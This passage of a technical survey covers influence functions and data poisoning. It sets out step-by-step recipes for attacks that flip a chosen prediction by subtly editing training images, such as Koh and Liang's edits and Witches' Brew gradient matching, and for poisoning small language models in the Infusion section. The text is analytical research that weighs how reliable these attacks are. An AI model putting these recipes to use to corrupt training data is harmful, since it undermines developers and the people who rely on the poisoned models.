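M = −s · y · I + s · (1 − s) · x θᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and x θᵀ is the table of products of each pixel with each weight. The first term arises because the example's gradient is a multiple of its picture, so editing the picture edits the gradient directly. The second arises because moving the picture along θ changes how well the model fits it. Both terms shrink to zero as s does, so edits to a picture that the model already classifies with near certainty have almost no effect.

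### Three points and a line

A tiny regression shows how good these estimates are. Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), and fit a line y = θx through the origin by least squares, with a loss of ½(y − θx)² per point. The solution is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

θ = (1 + 4 + 6) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 11/14 ≈ 0.786

Removing the third point would change θ to 5/5 = 1, an increase of 0.214. The influence estimate of this change is the third point's gradient, −x(y − θx) = 15/14, divided by the total curvature, n · H, which equals the sum of the squares, 14. This gives 15/196, or 0.077, just over a third of the true change.

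The estimated change has the right direction, but the formula uses the wrong curvature. It divides by 14, the curvature from all three points, when it should divide by 5, the curvature from the two that remain. The third point contributes the other 9.

If we instead keep the point and move its input from 3 to 3.1, the new θ is 11.2/14.61, a change of −0.0191. The mixed derivative is 2θx − y = 38/14, so the predicted change is −(1/14) · (38/14) · 0.1 = −0.0194. The estimate is off by less than 2% because the edit hardly changes the curvature.

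| Change to the third point | Total curvature afterwards | Actual change in θ | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 5 | +0.214 | +0.077 |
| Cut its weight by a tenth | 13.1 | +0.0082 | +0.0077 |
| Move its input from 3 to 4 | 21 | −0.167 | −0.194 |
| Move its input from 3 to 3.1 | 14.61 | −0.0191 | −0.0194 |

The method estimates the effects of small edits better than those of removals because it is a straight-line approximation, which is more accurate for small changes. It can also estimate changes in loss. For example, a test point at (4, 4) has a loss of 0.367. Moving the training input to 3.1 raises this loss by 0.068, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.066.

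Removing one example out of three is an extreme case. In ordinary least squares, the examples' shares of the curvature (statisticians call them leverages) add up to the number of parameters. With ten parameters and 50,000 examples, the average share is 0.0002, so removing one example is a small change. When there are as many parameters as examples, and neural networks often have more, the average share can approach 1 and the estimate for a removal becomes nearly useless.

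### Computing the estimate without the Hessian

ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian H has about 120 trillion entries and is too large to store or invert in practice. The formulas use only the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient, which one can compute from Hessian-vector products Hv without forming H itself.

A Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation computes it with about as much computation as one gradient, without constructing H. In the three-point example, raising θ by 0.001 raises the summed gradient by 0.014, so the total curvature is 0.014 / 0.001 = 14.

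Koh and Liang use these products in two ways. The conjugate gradient method turns the inversion into a minimisation. The vector t that minimises

½ t · Ht − v · t

is H⁻¹v, because the gradient of this expression, Ht − v, is zero there. Each step of the search needs one product Ht. An exact answer takes as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good one. Every product still runs through the whole training set, though, so Koh and Liang also tried a stochastic method called LiSSA, which uses the series

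H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

and estimates each H from a randomly sampled example. If H were the single number 0.5, the series would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, as it should. On MNIST logistic regression with 55,000 examples, ten repeats of 5,000 samples were enough for accurate estimates.

Computing H⁻¹ g(test) first also saves work, because the same result can then be multiplied by the gradient or mixed derivative of each training example.

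The series diverges if H has negative curvature in some direction, which can happen when training stops before reaching a minimum. With H = −0.1, the terms are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and keep growing. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature before inverting. In the example with curvatures of 10 and 0.01, damping of 0.1 changes the two moves from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.10 and 0.09. This makes the calculation stable but removes most of the move in the flat direction, whether or not retraining would produce that move. Many researchers also replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs and has no negative curvature for the common losses.

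EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the curvature matrix with an approximation that takes little compute to invert. It treats each layer separately. Each entry in the gradient for a layer's weights is an incoming activation times the gradient at one of the layer's outputs, so EK-FAC builds two small matrices, one for how the activations vary together and one for how the output gradients do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each small matrix has a million entries, while the full curvature matrix has a trillion. EK-FAC finds the principal directions of each small matrix, combines them, measures the actual curvature along every combined direction, and divides the gradient's component in that direction by the curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with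 up to 52 billion parameters.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested the method on a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers. Fitting the two matrices for every layer took 1.17 hours, and each comparison then took 3.6 seconds. A rival method that keeps only the Hessian's largest curvatures took about 120 times as long per comparison and gave poor estimates. Leaving out the attention layers cut the time per comparison to 2.6 seconds but also lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

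### Tests against retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining, so the estimates can be checked by actually retraining. Koh and Liang found that the two matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It hadn't converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a misclassified test image had a correlation of 0.86.

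"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tested a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing training examples, because the second derivative carries no information about how close an example is to the corner. Computing influence on a slightly smoothed loss, with the same trained weights, raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects to 0.95. Rectified linear units in neural networks have similar corners.

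*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) began with a network even smaller than the tiny one in the 2017 test, trained on the Iris flower measurements, so that the exact Hessian could be computed. The rank correlation between the estimated effects of training examples and those found by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it, as the curvature of the loss rose. Replacing the exact Hessian with the stochastic estimate made only a slight difference, so faulty inversion wasn't the main problem in these small networks.

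They then tested standard image networks. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated effects and the effects measured by retraining, for networks trained with weight decay. Each correlation covers the 40 training images with the most influence on one test image.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
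|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, and the accuracy of the estimates varies a lot between test images. For the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues found correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The good results also came from the most influential training images, and agreement was much worse for images of modest influence. Weight decay doesn't always help. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the ResNet-18 figure was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

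On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining was itself unreliable. Training the original network for two more passes through all 1.2 million images lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.68. The effect of removing a single image would probably be too small to detect against a change that large.

### What the estimate approximates in a deep network

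A low correlation with retraining can mean that the estimate is wrong, or that retraining measures something else as well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

1. The formula describes a shift from the existing solution, but training from scratch can end at a different one.
2. Damping holds the parameters near where they were.
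3. If the original training stopped early, retraining adds the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula is a straight-line approximation.
5. Conjugate gradients or LiSSA solve the equations only roughly.

The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tried, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model. They argue that these parts aren't errors, because the formula estimates a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts from the trained network and looks for new parameters that raise the loss on the removed example, with one penalty for changing the predictions on the training data and another for moving far from the original parameters. With the cross-entropy loss, the first penalty amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities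 instead of the true labels.

They removed 20 random MNIST images, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates for the test loss with three kinds of answer. The figures are Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
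| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates match the PBRF impressively well, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. The match is less surprising than it looks, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from the assumptions behind the formula. An estimate of the PBRF seems good enough for finding mislabelled examples, and they argue that it can also be used to design data poisoning. But the estimates were close to worthless for predicting the effect of deleting data and retraining.

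The two studies disagree on some details. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch gave similar results to retraining from the trained parameters, while Bae and colleagues found a large gap. Basu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall as networks grew wider, but in the later tests the straight-line error shrank with width. Differences in training length and in the networks used may explain these disagreements, though neither paper confirms this.

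Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, trace the trouble to the training run. They prove that a strictly convex loss isn't necessary. If H is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a flat point near the old one, and the formula finds it. But nothing guarantees that retraining would arrive there. If d is the gap per unit of w that reweighting has opened up after some number of steps, the next step with learning rate η changes it to

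d − η · H d − η · g(z)

with H and g(z) taken at the current parameters. Where the curvature is positive, the H d term pulls the two runs together. Where it is negative, the gap feeds on itself. Schioppa and colleagues measured curvatures as low as −5 in a ResNet. At a learning rate of 0.01 this multiplies the gap by 1.05 at each step, which comes to a factor of about 130 over 100 steps if the curvature persists. They conclude that influence predicts the result of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that its accuracy fades as training goes on, even with all randomness fixed. What still works is fixing a wrong prediction by taking a few steps on the influential examples.

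TracIn, a popular shortcut, avoids the Hessian by adding up products of training and test gradients at saved checkpoints. It leaves out the H d term in their formula, so its estimate for each step omits the effect of earlier changes.

### Corrections for leverage and flat directions

One repair follows directly from the three-point example. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide the estimate for each example by 1 − h, where h is its share of the curvature. For the third point h is 9/14, and 0.077 divided by 5/14 is 0.214, exactly the true change. The correction is exact for least squares because the loss has the same curvature everywhere. For logistic regression it is approximate, with

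h = p · (1 − p) · x · H⁻¹ x

where p is the predicted probability and H is now the total curvature rather than the average.

They tested the rescaled version on image, text and audio data by fitting logistic regressions to fixed features and removing up to 5% of the examples. In nearly every case, ordinary influence underestimated the effect and the rescaled version was close. One of the datasets has 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, so there are more parameters than examples. Strong regularisation made the two methods agree, because it adds curvature that doesn't disappear when examples are removed. In another test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. Ordinary influence underestimated how much this image had changed the prediction, so a search for poisoned data might have missed it.

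Rescaling estimates the effect of each removal separately and adds the results. Removing the second and third points together raises θ by 0.214, but the rescaled estimates add up to only 0.129, because each is calculated as if the other point were still in the data and limiting the change in θ. Ordinary influence gives 0.015. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the error stays small if the examples affect the fit in mostly different directions, which is more plausible with thousands of features than with one. None of these tests involved training a whole deep network.

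Flat directions cause a separate problem. In *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) note that the inverse Hessian turns tiny gradients in these directions into huge parameter changes, and that damping suppresses these changes but biases the estimate. They choose a subset of parameters that matter for the edited data, solve for those without damping and leave the rest unchanged. In five tests in which a network had to forget one class of data, changing 10% of the parameters kept accuracy up to 2.12 percentage points higher than earlier influence methods did. The gain is modest, and the method depends on choosing the right parameters.

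Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting anything. Instead of a single learned solution, they consider a cloud of parameter settings around it, in which settings with a lower training loss are more probable. If the probability is proportional to exp(−total training loss), calculus gives

rate of change of the average test loss with the weight on z = −covariance of (test loss, loss on z)

The covariance is positive if settings that fit z well also tend to fit the test example well, in which case more weight on z lowers the test loss. In a narrow bowl-shaped minimum, the covariance formula reduces to the ordinary one. In a flat valley, where H has no inverse, the covariance still exists as long as something keeps the sampled settings from spreading without limit. The method requires sampling many settings of a large network and deciding how far they may spread.

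### Influence when training is random

Even a perfect influence estimate for one training run may not hold for the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when it came later.

Averaging over runs doesn't fully solve this, because it hides how the effect varies between runs. Suppose that deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average effects are equal, but a developer who will retrain once should delete the first example, while one who will train many times and keep the best model should delete the second.

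Panda and colleagues define influence as how easily one can tell from a result, such as the test loss, whether the training set included a given example. They prove that after many similar training steps this reduces to one number, μ, the distance between the centers of two bell curves with standard deviation 1. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the example's deletion 26% of the time if μ = 1 and 91% of the time if μ = 3. Estimating μ by brute force takes hundreds of training runs. Their algorithm estimates it from a single run by comparing, at every step, how well the gradients of batches with and without the example align with the test gradient. Its scores were far more consistent across random seeds than those of ordinary influence functions or TracIn. They also used the method to identify poisoned examples in the instruction-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

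### Differentiating through the training run

The remaining approach differentiates the training procedure itself instead of using the formula with H⁻¹. The two approaches can disagree even on the sign of the effect, as the three points show. Suppose training starts from θ = 0 and takes two gradient steps, each 0.05 times the summed gradient, which gives θ = 0.715. Extra weight on the third point would raise this θ at a rate of 0.14 per unit, because the line passed below that point during both steps. At the minimum, extra weight lowers θ. The inverse-Hessian formula, computed at 0.715, gives −0.03, which has the wrong sign for the model that training produced.

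A derivative of the final result with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weights on the examples, is called a metagradient. The method in *MAGIC* computes it with an algorithm called REPLAY, which works backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step. Work out how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the test loss through that step, and record it.
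3. Work out how the parameters before the step affected the test loss.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up the contributions.

Computing an exact metagradient by backpropagating through training requires the parameters at every step, which would take too much storage for a large model. As *GUILD* (2026) explains, REPLAY saves only a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them as needed. For T training steps, this adds about T · log T steps of work. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, reports exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters.

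Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same seed and batch order, and comparing the rankings of the predicted and actual losses. The average rank correlation over test examples is called the linear datamodeling score. The score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, where EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, while EK-FAC's were off by orders of magnitude.

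This success depends on fixing the seed, because the training data cannot explain variation that comes from randomness. Predicting the average result of a fresh run requires repeating the calculation over many seeds. The method is also still a linear approximation, and its accuracy fell when the researchers removed 20% of the data. Each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on a single processor, which is faster than EK-FAC, but for thousands of images the method is far slower than EK-FAC. Chen and colleagues are working on ways to recover the metagradients of many test examples at once.

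Training must also respond smoothly to the weights, but with many standard recipes it doesn't. A workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

Long training runs may set a harder limit. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tried the method on a whole training run of a language model with 86 million parameters, and the numbers overflowed. Clipping them kept the calculation going, but the scores were only 0.17 to 0.22, which the paper describes as near chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, the scores were 0.86 to 0.99. This is roughly what one would expect from Schioppa and colleagues' analysis. Even exact derivatives don't help if two nearly identical runs diverge so much that a linear approximation can't capture the difference.

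### Evidence from language models

For language models, researchers have usually relied on the estimates that need less computation, and these have a poor record. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blame the errors in approximating H⁻¹ at this scale, the uncertain convergence of fine-tuning, and the fact that the parameters can change without changing the model's behaviour. Better computation could fix only the first of these problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

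Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the estimates at least identify the right examples. In four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they studied when a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on this behaviour. They then took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, doubled its weight or deleted it, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak, unstable and sometimes opposite to the prediction, and trying other weights didn't help.

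Luo and colleagues then kept the chosen instructions but rewrote the responses, either to decline or to answer. This moved the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The ranking therefore contains information about which examples matter, even though the formula failed to predict the effect of changing their weights, which is what it is meant to do. Part of that failure may come from how the researchers measured behaviour. Influence estimates a change in the probability of certain responses, but they counted how often the model declined, and that count can stay the same while the probabilities shift. The rewriting results also don't show that the mixed derivative works on language models, because a new response is a large change and the researchers used influence only to choose which examples to rewrite.

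## Small edits to training examples that change a chosen prediction

Koh and Liang used the influence formula for altered training inputs to find pixel changes to training images that would make a classifier mislabel particular test images.

### Dogs, fish and one edited picture

They started with Inception v3, a large network already trained on ImageNet, and froze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn a picture into 2,048 numbers, called its features, and training only adjusts the weights that turn those features into a score for "dog" or "fish". The training set had 900 pictures of each animal, and the trained classifier got 591 of 600 test images right.

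Koh and Liang then took each of those 591 test images separately and looked for a change to a single training image that would flip the prediction. The attack resembles projected gradient descent (PGD), but with retraining after each step:

1. For every pixel of the training image, compute whether raising it would raise or lower the loss on the test image once the last layer has been retrained.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
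3. Project back onto the images that have the same 8-bit representation as the original, meaning that every value still rounds to the same one of 256 levels.
4. Retrain the last layer and repeat, 100 times in all.

With the symbols used for influence functions, and Π for the projection, one step is

new training image = Π( current training image + α · sign(−g(test) · H⁻¹ M) )

The label stays correct throughout. Computing the mixed derivative M requires differentiating through the whole of Inception, including the frozen layers.

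Koh and Liang edited the training set separately for each test image. Editing one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Editing two flipped 77%, and editing ten flipped all but one. Because the edits differed for each test image, these figures don't mean that the same ten edits could flip nearly all the predictions at once. Koh and Liang also tried to flip the predictions for 30 photographs of Koh's dog with the same edit, chosen to raise the average loss on those photographs. Editing one training image flipped 16 of the 30 predictions.

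### Why such a small edit was enough

Koh and Liang compared how far the edits moved the images with the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The edited images moved by less than 1% of that distance when measured in pixels, but by about the full distance when measured in features.

An edited picture of this kind is close to being an adversarial example for the frozen layers, except that the attacker wants it to land in a useful place among the features rather than to get a wrong label. One can see this by splitting the mixed derivative in two:

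M = (rate at which the parameter gradient changes with the features) × (rate at which the features change with the pixels)

The second factor is the frozen layers' sensitivity to their input, so in this experiment sensitivity to the training data depends partly on sensitivity to the input. If the frozen layers had amplified small pixel changes less, the same edit would have changed the last layer's weights less, other things being equal.

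The edits also pushed the features in directions in which the training images vary little. These are the flat directions, which the inverse Hessian gives more weight to. With 1,800 training images and 2,048 features, there are at least 248 independent directions in which no training image has any component. Only a penalty on large weights limits the classifier's weights in those directions. A test image will usually have some component there, and if an edit gives one training image a component there too, that image can determine the weight almost alone. Koh and Liang describe the result as overfitting and expect the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

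Editing ambiguous or mislabelled training images worked well for changing predictions. The image whose edit flipped the predictions for 16 photographs of the dog shows both a dog and a fish. The model gave its label a probability of only 77%, compared with at least 90% for every other training image. The probability on the wrong label, s, was therefore 0.23 for this image and at most 0.10 for the others. The first term of the mixed derivative is proportional to s, so it was more than twice as large for this image as for any other.

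### An edit that a saved picture would lose

Koh and Liang's edits are invisible because the edited picture rounds to exactly the same stored levels as the original. If the software rounds to the nearest level, no value can move by more than half a level. The usual CIFAR-10 budget for test images is 8 levels, sixteen times as much. (Inception's standard input has 268,203 values, so a great many tiny moves can still add up.)

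But this also means saving the edited picture at 8 bits would erase the edit, so an attacker couldn't deliver it by posting photographs on a website for someone else to collect. They would have to write unrounded numbers directly into the victim's training data, and someone with that access could do worse things more easily.

Koh and Liang present the attack as a serious security risk for systems whose training data outsiders can influence. The experiment is better evidence of sensitivity than of a practical threat, because it allowed only edits that rounding removes when the image is saved. It shows that altering one of 1,800 training images, by less than an image file can record, can change the prediction for another image. Edits of one or two whole pixel levels would survive saving and still be very hard to see. They would probably work at least as well, but the experiment did not test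 them.

### What changes when the whole network is retrained

Freezing most of the network makes the attack much easier. The attacker knows exactly which features the victim will use, and influence estimates are accurate because fitting only the last layer is close to logistic regression.

The attacker loses both advantages if the victim trains every layer from a random start. The network then forms its features during training, partly in response to the edited pictures, and a different random start gives different parameters. Most training programs also shift, crop and mirror the images at random (data augmentation), so the network rarely trains on an edited picture exactly as the attacker made it.

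Whether a feature-collision attack works can depend on which layers the victim trains. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of a fish as a dog. They edit some dog pictures, within a pixel limit, until the network's frozen layers give them nearly the same features as the fish. The last layer learns to label those features "dog", so it labels the fish "dog" too. If the victim trains all the layers, however, the network can learn features that distinguish the fish from the edited dogs.

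Attacking a fully trained network requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses pixels that make the final parameters misclassify the target, but those parameters come from minimising the training loss on the same pixels. An exact solution requires differentiating through the entire training run. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, differentiated through only a few training steps at a time, using 24 networks at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data.

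### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled picture

Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper attack. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The easy way would be to add that photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador", but anyone checking the labels would notice. The attacker instead edits real photographs of Labradors so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would have. It goes like this:

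1. Take an ordinary trained network and hold its parameters still.
2. Compute the parameter gradient for the otter photograph with the label "Labrador".
3. Choose a small set of Labrador photographs from the training data, and add up their parameter gradients with their correct labels.
4. Change the pixels of those photographs, within a limit, so that the two gradients point in more nearly the same direction. Apply random shifts, crops and mirroring at each step, so that the edit survives data augmentation.
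5. After 250 steps, start again from new random edits, and keep the best of eight attempts.

The attack maximises the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Geiping and colleagues use a measure that ignores length because gradients vary a lot in size during training.

An example with two parameters shows why changing the gradient's direction is enough. Suppose the mislabelled otter's gradient is (2, 0) and the Labrador photographs' summed gradient is (−1, 3) before editing. A training step of 0.1 against the summed gradient raises the loss on "otter is a Labrador" by about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the edits change the sum to (1, 3), the same step lowers that loss by about 0.2. The cosine similarity between the otter's gradient and the sum rises only from −0.32 to 0.32, and the sum's larger component is unchanged, so the network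 still learns to recognise Labradors.

This attack leaves out the Hessian. It relies on the same gradient products that TracIn sums to estimate influence, but it still needs the mixed derivative.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, every step on the poisoned data lowers the attacker's loss. The first condition may not hold, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of parameters and the victim's network passes through many others. The researchers therefore measured the alignment during training. With clean data it was positive at first and then turned negative, while with poisoned data it stayed positive. In these tests, edits made for one finished network carried over to other networks, including unfinished ones.

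On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 1% of the training images by up to 16 levels per colour value, and new ResNet-18 networks were then trained from scratch. These networks gave the target the attacker's chosen wrong label 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 3.75% and 1.25% for two feature-collision methods. When the networks were trained with data augmentation that the attacker had not accounted for, the success rate fell to 32.5%.

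The attack also worked on ImageNet, where it took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Editing about 600 images, or 0.05% of the training set, by up to 8 levels was enough to poison a ResNet-18 in 80% of attempts. Koh and Liang edited a similar share of their training data, but that was only one picture in 1,800. The ImageNet edits were also up to sixteen times as large, and they remain when the images are saved. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the need for more and larger edits comes from retraining the whole network.

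An attacker does not need full knowledge of the victim model. Geiping and colleagues edited 0.1% of the images in ImageNet by up to 32 levels, a generous limit, and uploaded the poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. The chosen label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs and ranked first in one.

### How much the results depend on the test

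A success rate of 90% can mislead readers about how reliable these attacks are. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that researchers had tested attacks with the same aim under different and often unrealistic conditions, and that small changes to those conditions had large effects. They built a common benchmark to compare attacks fairly.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Schwarzschild and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. In transfer learning, the victim reuses an existing network's features, which the attacker may or may not know. In the other three columns, the victim trains a network from scratch, and the attacker may edit 1% of the images by up to 8 levels. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are versions of feature collision that surround the target with several edited images.

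| Attack | Transfer, features known | Transfer, features unknown | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, MobileNetV2 | From scratch, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 1 or less | 1 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Witches' Brew | not listed | not listed | 45 | 25 | 8 |

The Feature Collision and Convex Polytope attacks both had a success rate of 0% against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the only change was that the attacker no longer knew the features, and to 3% or less when the victim trained the whole network.

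Witches' Brew did far better than the others, but its 45% success rate is half the 90% its developers reported for the same kind of network and share of edited images. The benchmark halves the pixel limit and uses its own fixed set of targets, which probably explains most of the difference. The attack worked poorly on VGG11, an older design that differs more from the ResNet-18 used to make the edits. When Geiping and colleagues made the edits with six networks, two of each design, success on VGG11 rose to 35%. They also report 36% rather than 25% for the single-network attack on MobileNetV2, so scores on the same benchmark can vary between teams.

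These attacks are also limited because the attacker has to choose the target photograph before training and can't control what the network does with other photographs. But the attack leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who tests the finished model in the usual way has no reason to suspect anything.

### Edits computed through the whole training run

Gradient matching avoids differentiating through training, but the REPLAY algorithm has since made such differentiation practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* used REPLAY in an attack that tries to lower accuracy on all test images rather than change one prediction. Earlier attacks on deep networks struggled to reduce accuracy by more than the share of the training data they corrupted.

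The attacker controls 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. At each step, the attack trains a new network from a random start, computes how every pixel of the 1,000 images affected the loss on held-out images, and moves each pixel in the direction that raises that loss. The attack lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same rules.

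The victim in that test used a training recipe that the researchers had modified to respond smoothly to changes in the data. An attacker can't normally choose the victim's recipe. When the researchers used the same poisoned images with a standard recipe, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

These edits are not small, though. Each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, so it could go from black to white, and the method could also change the labels. The experiment shows how much control someone who can differentiate through training can gain by editing 2.5% of the data, but it is weak evidence about edits that a person would miss.

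### Influence-guided edits to a hundred images

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied Koh and Liang's formula to networks with no frozen layers. They used EK-FAC in place of the exact inverse Hessian and edited many training images together.

They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. For each test image and each target label, they used influence scores to pick the 100 training images whose removal would most help the target label. They edited these images with PGD to raise the estimated probability of the target label, then repeated the tenth epoch with the edited images, starting from the network as it was after the ninth. Editing these images worked much better than editing random ones.

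The attack raised the probability of the target label in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. The target was the network's first choice in 37% of trials after the attack, compared with 10% before. The 10% arises because Rosser and colleagues paired each of 200 test images with all ten labels, one of which was already the network's first choice. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack made the target the first choice 547 times, or 30% of the time.

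Random changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Rosser and colleagues also compared their attack with adding the test image to the training set under the wrong label. Their edits usually worked better than one mislabeled copy and generally worse than a hundred, though they came close to matching a hundred in some trials.

Rosser and colleagues call the pixel changes imperceptible, but their size is hard to determine. They give a limit of 1.0 and 50 steps of 0.001, but not the scale on which they measured pixels. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.0 allows any change. But if each step moves a pixel by at most 0.001, the total change can't exceed 0.05, which is about 13 of 256 levels on that scale. If the researchers first standardised the images, as is common for CIFAR-10, 0.05 would be only about 3 levels. Either change would be within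 the range of other attacks that researchers call imperceptible, but both figures depend on assumptions about the code.

The larger problem is that the effect was strongest when only the last epoch used the edited images, and generally shrank as retraining started earlier, up to a full run of ten epochs from scratch. This would be expected from an estimate that describes small changes to a finished network. A real victim would normally train on the edited data from the beginning, but the headline results come from the setting that suits the attack best. Witches' Brew has much better evidence that an attack can work when the victim trains from scratch, although it edits several times as many images.

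Edits made for the ResNet sometimes worked on a simple convolutional network, and vice versa, but the effect was weaker than on the network they were made for and depended heavily on the pair of labels. For some pairs, the target label's probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but these are the best results for each pair, so a typical attempt would do worse.

### Language models

The same method had much less effect on text. Rosser and colleagues first tried it on a small transformer trained to apply Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples to try to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. They changed the embeddings directly, which a real attacker couldn't do by editing text. In one example, the wrong shift became clearly more likely, but the model remained confident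 in the right one. The attack worked better on some shifts than on others, in a pattern that followed how the model had learned to do the arithmetic. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly amplifies tendencies the model already has.

They then trained a language model with 8 million parameters on short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" where it would normally predict "bee". This time they replaced actual words and word parts, about 19 in each of 100 stories, or roughly a tenth of the text, which a reader could notice. Some of the changes are also hard to explain. To make the model predict "cat" instead of "bee", the search removed "cat" and added "bee" and "hive". Across 90 pairs of animals, the target animal's probability usually rose, and by more than that of the other animals. But the target overtook the original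 animal in only about 0.1% of the places where it could have. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that their current attacks would survive a full training run, or the further training developers do afterwards.

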